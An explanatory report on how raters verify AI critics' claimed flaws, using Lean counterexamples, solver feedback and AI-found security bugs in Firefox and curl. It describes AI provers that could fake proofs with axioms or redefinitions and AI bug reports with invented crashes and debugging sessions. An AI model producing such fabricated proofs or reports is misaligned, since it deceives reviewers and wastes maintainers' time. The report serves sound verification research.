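| Did the author claim this for every n, or only for n below 40? | The rater |

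If the author made the claim only for n below 40, the claim is true and the flag is wrong, even though the Lean proof is valid.

The critic also has to negate the claim correctly. The negation of "every n gives a prime" is "some n doesn't", not "no n does", which is false because n = 0 gives 41. *h1* (2026) therefore instructs its AI prover to put the entire original theorem, with all its assumptions, inside the negation.

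### Checking a proof from an untrusted critic

*Validating a Lean Proof*, a section of the Lean Language Reference, puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead. An AI critic could leave part of a proof unfinished, add the conclusion it wants as a new axiom, or redefine a symbol so that the statement no longer means what it appears to mean. The command `#print axioms` exposes the first two by listing everything the proof assumes.

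The manual recommends a tool called comparator to catch the third. Someone the rater trusts writes the statement in a separate file and leaves the proof blank. The critic supplies a proof, and comparator checks that the critic's statement and all the definitions it depends on match the trusted ones. In its strictest mode, comparator also runs the proof through several independently written kernels.

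A past bug shows why a second check is useful. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that one command in older versions of Lean could indicate success even though the kernel had not checked the result in the normal way. At least three claimed proofs by the AI model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 involved this bug, which Lean's developers have since fixed.

### False steps and false theorems

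Suppose a proof says that n² + n is even for every natural number n because n² and n are both even. That reason is wrong, since 1 is odd, but the theorem is true because n² + n equals n(n + 1), and one of two consecutive numbers is always even. A critic who cites n = 1 is therefore right to flag the step but would be wrong to flag the theorem, so a rater has to check whether the refutation is about the step or the theorem.

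Other steps go wrong because the conclusion doesn't follow from what came before. To show this, a critic needs a case where the premises hold and the conclusion fails, such as x = −2 for the step "x² = 4, so x = 2". *Bennett's Conjecture in Lean 4* (2026) uses this method on arguments by the philosopher Spinoza.

That example works only if the author hasn't already assumed that x is positive. A formal version of a step must include every assumption in force at that point, or the critic can appear to refute a valid step. *Maestro* (2026) describes an AI system for writing formal proofs that has a separate judge for claimed refutations. The judge can reject a counterexample by showing that the context rules it out. It certifies a refutation only if Lean has accepted either a proof of the exact negation or a faithful example in which the premises hold and the conclusion fails.

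A critic's failure to prove a step in Lean doesn't show that the step is false, because a proof attempt can also fail due to a typing mistake, a time limit or a missing theorem in Lean's library. The *h1* instructions call "I cannot prove it, so it must be false" a fallacy. *Magenta* (2026) has an AI model sort failed Lean proofs into mathematical errors and coding errors, with instructions to count unclear cases and unsolved problems as coding errors. A critic that followed the same rule would report fewer false flaws but also omit some real ones.

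### Refuted, uncertified or inconclusive

*Lean Disprove* (2026) describes a command that AI coding agents can use to look for counterexamples. It examines the form of a statement and chooses a search method, such as trying every case in a finite range, sampling at random or calling an outside solver. If it finds a promising case, it tries to build a Lean proof of the negation. It then returns one of three verdicts:

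- *Refuted* means that Lean accepted the proof.
- *Witness uncertified* means that the search found a candidate counterexample, but the command could not get Lean to certify it.
- *Inconclusive* means that the search found no candidate.

These verdicts give a rater much of the information that a critic of code should also provide when it has no failing test. A rater can often check an uncertified witness another way, such as with a calculator, but can learn little from an inconclusive search without knowing how thorough it was. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) describes a project that treats the results similarly. An AI "refuter" starts by assuming that each new formal statement is false, empty or wrong in scope. If it produces a runnable counterexample, another agent reruns it before anyone changes the statement. Nobody treats a failed search as evidence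 that the statement is true.

In a pilot test, Lean Disprove never refuted a true statement. Its design should ensure this, since it reports a refutation only after Lean accepts it. It is harder to determine how many false statements such a tool can refute.

### Training a model to disprove

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Disprove*, trained AI models to disprove mathematical claims. Because few collections of false mathematical statements exist, they made their own by removing assumptions from true theorems. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every natural number n below 40. Without the upper limit on n, the claim is false, and 40 is a counterexample.

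Suppose a theorem has the form "if H₁(x) and H₂(x) hold, then C(x) holds." If H₁ is necessary, removing it leaves a false claim, so some x satisfies H₂ but not C. That x must also violate H₁, because otherwise it would refute the original theorem. The researchers used this fact to train an AI model. The model received most of the reward for proving that its x refuted the new claim, and a smaller part for proving only that x violated H₁, which is usually easier. It could therefore learn from problems that it didn't fully solve.

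Li and colleagues produced about 575,000 problems in this way. They first removed assumptions that a theorem's proof didn't use. But a proof can use an assumption that the theorem doesn't need, so some of the new claims may still be true.

They trained one small model to propose counterexamples in ordinary language and another to prove in Lean that the counterexamples work. They then compared the pair with nine other models on three sets of problems:

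| Problems | Refuted in one attempt: best other model | Refuted in one attempt: trained pair | Refuted in nine attempts: best other model | Refuted in nine attempts: trained pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,058 from textbooks on counterexamples | 127 | 222 | 224 | 302 |
| About 3,000 from the reasoning steps of AI-written proofs | 144 | 213 | 234 | 295 |
| About 3,000 AI translations of theorems into Lean | 111 | 174 | 249 | 313 |

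Even with nine attempts, the trained pair refuted only 29% of the textbook problems. Some of the problems it failed to refute may have had no counterexample. An AI model had translated them into Lean, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that the test sets contain errors. All the models compared are now old, and current ones would probably refute more.

The second row comes closest to checking a proof one step at a time. Another AI system had tried to prove a collection of theorems, and the models tried to refute the steps it had used. The trained pair refuted about 10% of the problems within nine attempts. Nobody had determined how many of the steps were false, so the share of errors the pair caught is unknown. The result does show that a critic can sometimes produce a machine-checked refutation of a single step, which locates the error in a proof without casting doubt on the theorem.

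Writing the formal proofs was much of the difficulty. On problems held back from training, the untrained pair of models, one proposing counterexamples and the other writing proofs, succeeded 26% of the time. Training only the first model raised this to 31%, while training only the second raised it to 47%. Many of the original failures may therefore have occurred because a model had a good counterexample but couldn't prove that it worked. However, the proof-writing model often ignored the suggested counterexample, so it may also have become better at finding its own.

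### Does a counterexample help an AI model judge a claim?

In *CRAFT* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026), seven AI models judged whether each of 50 claims about machine learning and optimization was true, false or uncertain. A program then searched for counterexamples, and the models reconsidered their answers in light of the results. None of the models became less accurate. The small model Qwen2.5 7B improved from 39 correct answers (78%) to 47 (94%).

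In that experiment, the program did the searching. Akhtar (2026), in *ClaimScope*, instead asked a model to provide its own counterexamples, as a critic would, and had a program check them. The model, Qwen3 8B, judged 72 claims, 39 of them false. It called all 39 false, but also 26 of the 33 true ones. The program's checks separated these 65 accusations as follows:

| Result of checking the model's counterexample | Claim really false | Claim really true |
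|---|---|---|
| Works | 15 | 0 |
| Doesn't work | 24 | 26 |

Overall, 60% of the accusations were correct. All of those with a working counterexample were correct, since a working counterexample proves the claim false, and 48% of those without one were also correct. A failed counterexample therefore made an accusation somewhat less credible but was far from showing that it was wrong.

Akhtar then told the model what the program had found and let it revise its answer. The model gave working counterexamples for 23 of the false claims, compared with 15 when it received only a general warning that its counterexample might be wrong. But it never reversed a verdict, and it judged 46 of the 72 claims correctly, compared with 47 after the general warning. The improvement in counterexamples came from correcting a minor error. Many of the original ones stated the wrong length for a list of numbers,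 and a simple rule that corrected the length also raised the total to 23.

The two experiments used different models and claims, so they don't show why the results differed. One possible reason is that CRAFT's program searched for counterexamples itself and could report that it had found none, which gave a model some reason to withdraw a false accusation. In Akhtar's experiment, the model was told only that a particular example had failed.

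Counterexamples can also help an AI model correct its own work. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, translated 64 safety requirements for a kidney dialysis machine into formulas. An AI model then answered 65 questions, each about what the machine had to do in a described state. They checked each answer with a *solver*, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. The solver looked for a situation that met all the requirements but contradicted the answer. If it found one, the model could try again, up to five times.

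The researchers varied what the model learned after a wrong answer:

| Feedback | Correct at the end | Wrong first answers repaired |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 12% |
| A message that the answer was wrong | 58.5% | 10% |
| The violated requirements | 80.0% | 59% |
| The violated requirements and a counterexample | 98.5% | 97% |

The counterexample added 18.5 percentage points, or 12 questions. A counterexample gives specific values that show exactly where the model's answer fails. For example, if a requirement says that an alarm must sound once the machine has infused more than 400 mL, the counterexample might be 401 mL with the alarm off.

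This experiment measured how well the model repaired its answers. It did not test whether a rater could tell true flags from false ones, and all the feedback concerned answers that the solver had rejected. The same solver also graded the final answers, so if a requirement had been translated wrongly, an answer that repeated the mistake could have received full marks.

### A valid refutation of the wrong statement

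Lean's treatment of subtraction shows how easily a mistranslation can happen. An author writes that (a − b) + b = a for all whole numbers. A critic translates this as follows:

```lean
∀ a b : ℕ, (a - b) + b = a
```

Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0. With a = 2 and b = 3, the left side of (a − b) + b = a is 0 + 3, which is 3 instead of 2. Lean will accept this as a refutation, but the author's claim is true. The critic has refuted a different statement, much as a test with the wrong expected result fails on correct code.

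Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such errors in five collections of mathematical problems used to test AI provers. Their automatic checks found 79 counterexamples across about 10,300 formal statements, including 55 in a collection of 5,560 called FormalMath. Some statements appear in several versions of the same collection, so fewer than 79 distinct problems are affected, but the checks find only errors that a simple search can expose. A few of the original problems were already wrong before translation, but a refutation of a well-known theorem's translation is usually evidence against the translation.

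A bad translation can also turn a hard claim into an easy one. The AI system Aristotle produced a valid Lean proof for number 124 of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the formal statement was weaker than the one Erdős had intended. Nobody noticed the difference until Aristotle found the proof, which was trivial.

An earlier draft of *Learning to Disprove* mistranslated one of its own examples, about a sequence of whole numbers in which each term depends on the previous four. The original theorem says that if certain terms have given values and the 13th term is not 420, then the 14th term is not 523. Without the condition on the 13th term, the claim is false, and a counterexample needs a 14th term of exactly 523. But the target in the draft was a sequence whose 14th term was *not* 523. An AI model provided one whose 14th term was 0, and the draft labeled the answer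 correct. Lean would have accepted a correct proof that this sequence met the target as written, but the sequence is consistent with the claim it was supposed to refute. The researchers have since corrected the example.

Even a careful translator may have to choose between several readings of a requirement. Hall and Eiers had an AI model translate each of their 64 requirements five times and used the solver to compare the results. For 12 requirements (19%), at least two translations meant different things. One requirement covered flow rates of "0 to 200 mL/min" and another covered "200 to 400 mL/min", and the translations disagreed about which applied at exactly 200. After the model rewrote the 12 requirements more precisely, all the translations agreed. But agreement doesn't prove that the new wording is what the engineers wanted, so a person still has to approve it.

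AI models are not yet reliable at detecting mistranslations. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a set of 92 problems with their Lean versions and asked it to check each pair for six kinds of error. It detected 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. These figures imply that it also raised an alarm in about half of the cases without an error, so an alarm has a likelihood ratio below 2. Newer models may do better.

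A rater can often catch a mistranslation by testing the counterexample outside Lean, against the author's words. In ordinary arithmetic, (2 − 3) + 3 is 2, so the counterexample to the subtraction claim fails. For n = 40, the rater gets 41 × 41, so that counterexample holds. This check is harder when the counterexample is an infinite sequence or an abstract structure, and the rater may then need a mathematician to compare the Lean statement with the author's.

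### Counterexamples that nothing can execute

Some claims have counterexamples that no program can check. Philosophers, for instance, test a proposed definition by describing a case that it gets wrong. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had AI models do this for 20 concepts, such as "friend", "game" and "to lie". One model gave a counterexample to a definition, another repaired the definition, and the models repeated these steps.

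The two researchers and three philosophy graduate students judged 60 of the counterexamples that Claude Opus 4.5 had written. They accepted 32% on average, while Opus accepted 60%. There was no answer key, so the difference doesn't show how many invalid counterexamples Opus accepted.

Opus accepted a counterexample in 88% of the cases where a person accepted it (84 of 96 judgments) and in 47% of the cases where a person rejected it (96 of 204). If the human judgments were always right, those would be Opus's confirmation and false-confirmation rates, with a likelihood ratio of 1.9. Opus may have accepted more counterexamples because it was judging its own.

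One counterexample to the definition of a game as "an activity done for fun" was a stressed professional poker player who doesn't enjoy playing, and everyone accepted it. A later counterexample was children playing make-believe without fixed rules. Opus accepted it, arguing that psychologists, game theorists and ordinary speakers all call this a game, but four of the five people said it wasn't a game. No program can settle that dispute, because the two sides disagree about what "game" means.

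The human judgments were inconsistent. Agreement between pairs of people ranged from a kappa of 0.10 to 0.38, while agreement between Opus and the human majority was 0.42. One proposed counterexample to defining "accuse" as saying that someone did something wrong was a mother telling her child, "You left the milk out again." Three people thought the counterexample was valid, one thought the mother was making an accusation and the definition handled it correctly, and another found the definition ambiguous.

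Opus's counterexamples also got worse in later rounds. By its own assessment, 69% of its first counterexamples to a definition were valid, but no more than 30% were valid in any round from the sixth to the tenth. The prompt asked for a counterexample in every round, and Opus kept supplying them.

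## What happened when maintainers received AI bug reports with reproducible cases?

A tool can detect memory errors without knowing what the software is for. Browsers and many other large programs contain code in C or C++, languages that let a program read or write outside the memory it has reserved. If a program reserves room for ten numbers and then writes an eleventh, the extra number may overwrite unrelated data without any visible effect. A program may also keep using memory it has already released, a mistake called *use-after-free*.

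A *sanitizer* detects these mistakes using extra checks that developers build into a special version of the program. When that version misuses memory, the sanitizer stops it and reports the kind of mistake and the line of code. The rater therefore has an oracle that nobody had to write, since no correct program puts an eleventh number into space for ten. The rater only has to confirm that the real program made the mistake on an input it could plausibly receive.

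A sanitizer for memory errors will not flag a program that lets someone log in with the wrong password. For logic errors like this one, the rater still has to find out what the program should have done. The flaws that AI developers publicize tend to be the kind that is easier to confirm. Anthropic (2026) lists the flaws found by its Claude models that have a public CVE number, an identifier in the main international catalog of security flaws. About two thirds are out-of-bounds or use-after-free memory errors. This may be because Claude searched a lot of C code, but flaws that are easy to confirm are also more likely to reach such a list.

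### Firefox bugs that came with test cases

In early 2026, Anthropic researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 look for unknown flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude reported a use-after-free error after twenty minutes. One researcher reproduced it on a separate virtual machine with the latest Firefox, and two others confirmed it. By the time they had filed the report, Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla encouraged the researchers to send everything in bulk without validating each case, even when they weren't sure that a crash mattered for security.

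Anthropic submitted 112 distinct reports. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* lists 22 security flaws, 14 of them of high severity, and 90 other bugs. The total is also 112, so apparently every report described a real bug, although only 20% described a security flaw. A number of the less serious reports showed Firefox failing assertions, which are checks that Mozilla's own developers had written into the code long before Claude tested it. Claude also found kinds of logic errors that *fuzzing*, the automated testing of software with huge numbers of unexpected inputs, had missed.

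According to Mozilla, minimal test cases in the reports let its security team verify each issue quickly, and engineers began landing fixes within hours. Mozilla told Ben Asher and colleagues that the minimal test cases, detailed proofs of concept and suggested patches had made the reports trustworthy.

Mozilla then built its own system, which writes and runs a test case for each suspected bug and drops those it can't reproduce. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that Mozilla had earlier asked models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to find flaws by reading risky code, but this produced too many false positives to use on a large scale. With Claude Mythos Preview, the new system found 271 of the security bugs that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of these high in severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. The article does not give the number of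 findings that Mozilla's engineers rejected, so the share they confirmed can't be calculated from these figures.

When AddressSanitizer, a widely used tool for detecting memory errors, reports an out-of-bounds or use-after-free error, Mozilla also saves time by assuming that an attacker could exploit it with enough effort. This probably overrates some bugs, but it lets engineers fix them instead of debating whether they are exploitable.

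One of Mozilla's rules refines the earlier condition that an artifact must test the real work. Firefox runs web pages in a restricted process, and some reports concern what an attacker who had already taken over that process could do next. To demonstrate such a flaw, the AI may change only the Firefox code that runs inside that process. A rater who dismissed every reproducer with modified code would miss real flaws.

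### curl before and after good reproducers became common

The maintainers of curl, an open-source data transfer tool with billions of installations, had a much worse start. In *Death by a thousand slops*, Stenberg (2025), curl's lead developer, complained that AI-written vulnerability reports were exhausting the team. His later slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), analyze one such report. It named a faulty function and described a crash, with a debugging session and the contents of the processor's registers. The function did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the AI had invented the debugging session and register contents that made it look as if the code had been run. Trying to reproduce the crash would expose this, but the team was having to reject reports many times a day.

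On February 1, 2026, curl stopped paying bounties for reported flaws and left HackerOne, the website where it had received reports. It returned in March after finding GitHub inadequate for handling them. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April, reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, but 15–16% were confirmed vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as before AI-written reports became common. More of the other reports described ordinary bugs. In October, he wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring. He also wrote that reporters now often sent good reproducers, and that creating one used to be a really complicated part of their work but now took "just a prompt or two".

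According to Stenberg's slides, judging each issue takes hours to days, and high-quality reports take longer than poor ones. This may be because a maintainer can dismiss nonsense quickly but has to work out the consequences of a real bug. The writing also slows maintainers down. Stenberg complains that every report runs to hundreds of lines and often repeats itself, and he would like the human reporter to explain the problem briefly first.

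The most detailed count comes from November 2026. After Anthropic found a serious flaw in curl, the project signed up for the company's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities with reproducers and, in many cases, suggested patches. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' initial verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
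|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability of low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

All 45 findings were reported as vulnerabilities, but only 11% were, although 91% identified a real problem. A reproducer can show that curl misbehaves on a certain input, but not that the misbehavior would help an attacker in any realistic situation, which was the usual point of disagreement. The one finding that was completely wrong came with a patch that would have replaced curl's correct approach and introduced the vulnerability the finding described.

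The 11% also depends on how curl separates vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs. The maintainers had recently decided to treat more of the unlikely cases as ordinary bugs, so they might have confirmed more of the same findings as vulnerabilities a year earlier. Mozilla might also have classified some of them differently under its rule about sanitizer reports.

### What bounty programs ask for

Companies that pay for bug reports have a strong interest in making them easy to check. Chromium's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ* asks reporters to attach their proof of concept as separate files, make it as small as possible and ensure that it works locally. A small file helps engineers find the cause and improves the chance that an automated system or the person assessing the report can reproduce the flaw. Reporters can earn a bonus for identifying the change that introduced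 the flaw.

Google wrote in July 2026 that assessing one security report had historically taken 5 to 30 minutes or more. An automated system now does part of this work by removing spam, duplicates and reports that don't clearly describe a flaw in Chrome, then looking for a proof of concept and testing the bugs it can reproduce. If a report has no proof of concept, people have to rely on its text. Chromium's *Shepherding AI Reports*, a guide for engineers who assess reports, warns that AI-written reports are "often nonsense" and that the important information is hard to find even in the good ones.

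Other companies have limited how many reports they receive. Ticong (2026) reports in *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* that Apple capped the number of open reports after unvalidated AI findings filled its review queue. According to Hale's *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (2026), GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private program. In October, Google's open-source bug bounty stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities because invalid AI submissions had overwhelmed its reviewers (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*).

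These decisions came months after invented reports had nearly vanished at curl. The end of curl's bounty may partly explain the drop, since a bounty encourages people to submit doubtful reports in the hope of being paid. But it can't be the whole explanation, because people from more than two dozen other projects reported the same rise in quality in an informal poll by Stenberg, including Firefox, which still has a bounty.

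Public vulnerability databases can have even looser requirements. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, summarizes an analysis by the software company JFrog of six advisories about the database SQLite. JFrog believes an AI wrote the advisories, which the US National Vulnerability Database had rated critical. One described a patch to a file that had not changed between the two versions in question. JFrog observed that no step in the system requires a proof of concept.

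### What Anthropic checks before it reports a flaw

Anthropic usually passes findings to one of six outside security firms. The firm reproduces the issue, decides whether the bug is real and how serious it is, and writes a report for the maintainers. By November 2, 2026, the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. Anthropic prioritizes findings that appear critical or highly severe, so the rate may not hold for the tens of thousands of unreviewed findings.

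The 94.2% also doesn't measure everything a maintainer would want to know. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the figure includes duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, such as those outside what the project tries to protect against. By a similarly generous standard, 91% of the curl findings were valid, although an outside firm hadn't necessarily checked them. The firms' high rate is compatible with curl's low one because the firms mostly found that something was wrong with the code, and curl's maintainers agreed but mostly didn't consider it a security problem.

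Experts also agree with Claude more often about whether a flaw exists than about how serious it is. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* reports figures from May 2026 for 1,752 findings that had been rated high or critical. Reviewers from the firms or Anthropic confirmed 91% as real, but only 62% as high or critical. Maintainers were more skeptical than these reviewers. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

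Human review could not keep up with the models. In October, Anthropic said it had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). OSS Scanner also sends unverified reports, so curl's maintainers were doing the review that outside firms do for other projects.

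### Confirmed but not fixed

Even a confirmed flaw can wait a long time for a fix. These are the totals that Anthropic published on November 2:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by the firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
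| Patched | 629 |

The firms had confirmed more than three times as many findings as Anthropic had reported after review. Some of the rest were duplicates, but Anthropic says many were real bugs it had not yet had the capacity to report. Of the 5,087 findings that reached maintainers, 12% had a patch.

Anthropic also keeps a public ledger with an entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report. An entry starts as a *hash*, a short code computed from the details of the finding, including the steps to reproduce it. When Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the code and check that they haven't changed. A match proves what Claude claimed and when Anthropic recorded it, but not that the claim was true.

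The security company VulnCheck used the ledger for a critical review in November 2026. Of 7,349 entries, it counted 217 marked fixed, another 4,866 reported to maintainers, 193 not yet reported, 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the small number of fixes "a staggering failure" and says the number had grown by only 15 since September.

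The ledger probably understates the fixes. Anthropic's own total was 629 patched findings on the same date, up from 421 in September, an increase of about 200 rather than 15. VulnCheck itself had found 442 published CVEs credited to Anthropic, twice the number of ledger entries marked fixed. More than 60% of the ledger's entries had also appeared since September, so many maintainers had little time to respond. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, likewise compared the review with Anthropic's figures and concluded that only part of the criticism held up.

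VulnCheck also doubts the 94.2% rate because there were many duplicates and withdrawals, and because curl had by then decided that 19 of the first 34 published findings were not vulnerabilities. Duplicates are weak evidence against the rate, since a bug that Claude reports twice is still a bug. Most of the findings that curl rejected were also real bugs. Withdrawals are harder to interpret because Anthropic withdraws entries for several reasons, including retractions and edits.

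VulnCheck's broader point still holds after these corrections, since even by Anthropic's count, nearly nine in ten reported findings had no known patch. A reproducer helps a maintainer see that a bug exists, but someone still has to find the cause, write a fix that breaks nothing else and release it. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort. At curl, a few of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through the long report and write the fix. Eleven of the bugs were still unresolved thirteen days after Anthropic's email arrived.

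### Did the reproducers make the difference?

Mozilla and curl both describe AI reports going from mostly useless to mostly accurate at roughly the same time as reproducers became common. But neither had a control group, and other changes in that period could also explain the improvement. Mozilla credits more capable models and better methods of directing them and filtering their output. A more capable model would file fewer false reports even without reproducers. At curl, ending the bug bounty also removed a reason to submit guesses.

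The people reporting bugs changed too. Anthropic's researchers checked their first Firefox reports by hand and learned from Mozilla which kinds of reports it wanted. curl has published 35 vulnerabilities found by Aisle, a company whose AI findings are "backed up by a team of skilled humans", according to *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026). Maintainers may read reports from such a source more charitably. But expertise doesn't guarantee that a high share of the reported issues will be vulnerabilities. An engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on curl in cooperation with OpenAI and reported 22 issues. The project was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability, according to Stenberg's weekly email of June 12, 2026.

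The field counts, including the 108 bugs found with AnyPoC that developers have confirmed, show that AI critics can find real flaws in heavily tested software and demonstrate them to its maintainers. They don't show how those maintainers would have judged the same flaws from prose alone. They also aren't confirmation rates, because nobody independently checked the maintainers' verdicts.

These cases suggest that acceptance depends heavily on the kind of claim. Mozilla apparently accepted all 112 of Anthropic's reports as bugs, curl accepted 11% of its 45 reports as vulnerabilities, and Meta's engineers confirmed 8 of the 41 changes they were asked about. All three sets of reports had something runnable behind them. Agreement was highest where the report claimed only that the browser had a bug, which a crash or failed assertion can often settle, and much lower where someone had to judge an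 attacker's opportunities or a developer's intentions.

The maintainers' statements about time are more direct evidence, but they are based on impressions. Mozilla found reports with small test cases quick to verify, while curl still needed hours or days for reports that often included good reproducers. The two were probably timing different things, since Mozilla described how long it took to see the bug, while curl's Stenberg also counted the time spent deciding whether it was a vulnerability.

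curl's records could support a better comparison. Since October 20, the project has handled reports of low and medium severity in public, and it received more than 50 in under four weeks. Stenberg (2026), in *Scrutinize our assessments*, explains that each report carries a label until the maintainers have assessed it, when they replace the label with their verdict. A researcher could therefore record whether each report had a working reproducer, how long the assessment took and how it ended. Flaws that come without a reproducer are probably harder to judge anyway, so a fair test would still have to hide the reproducer from some maintainers at random.
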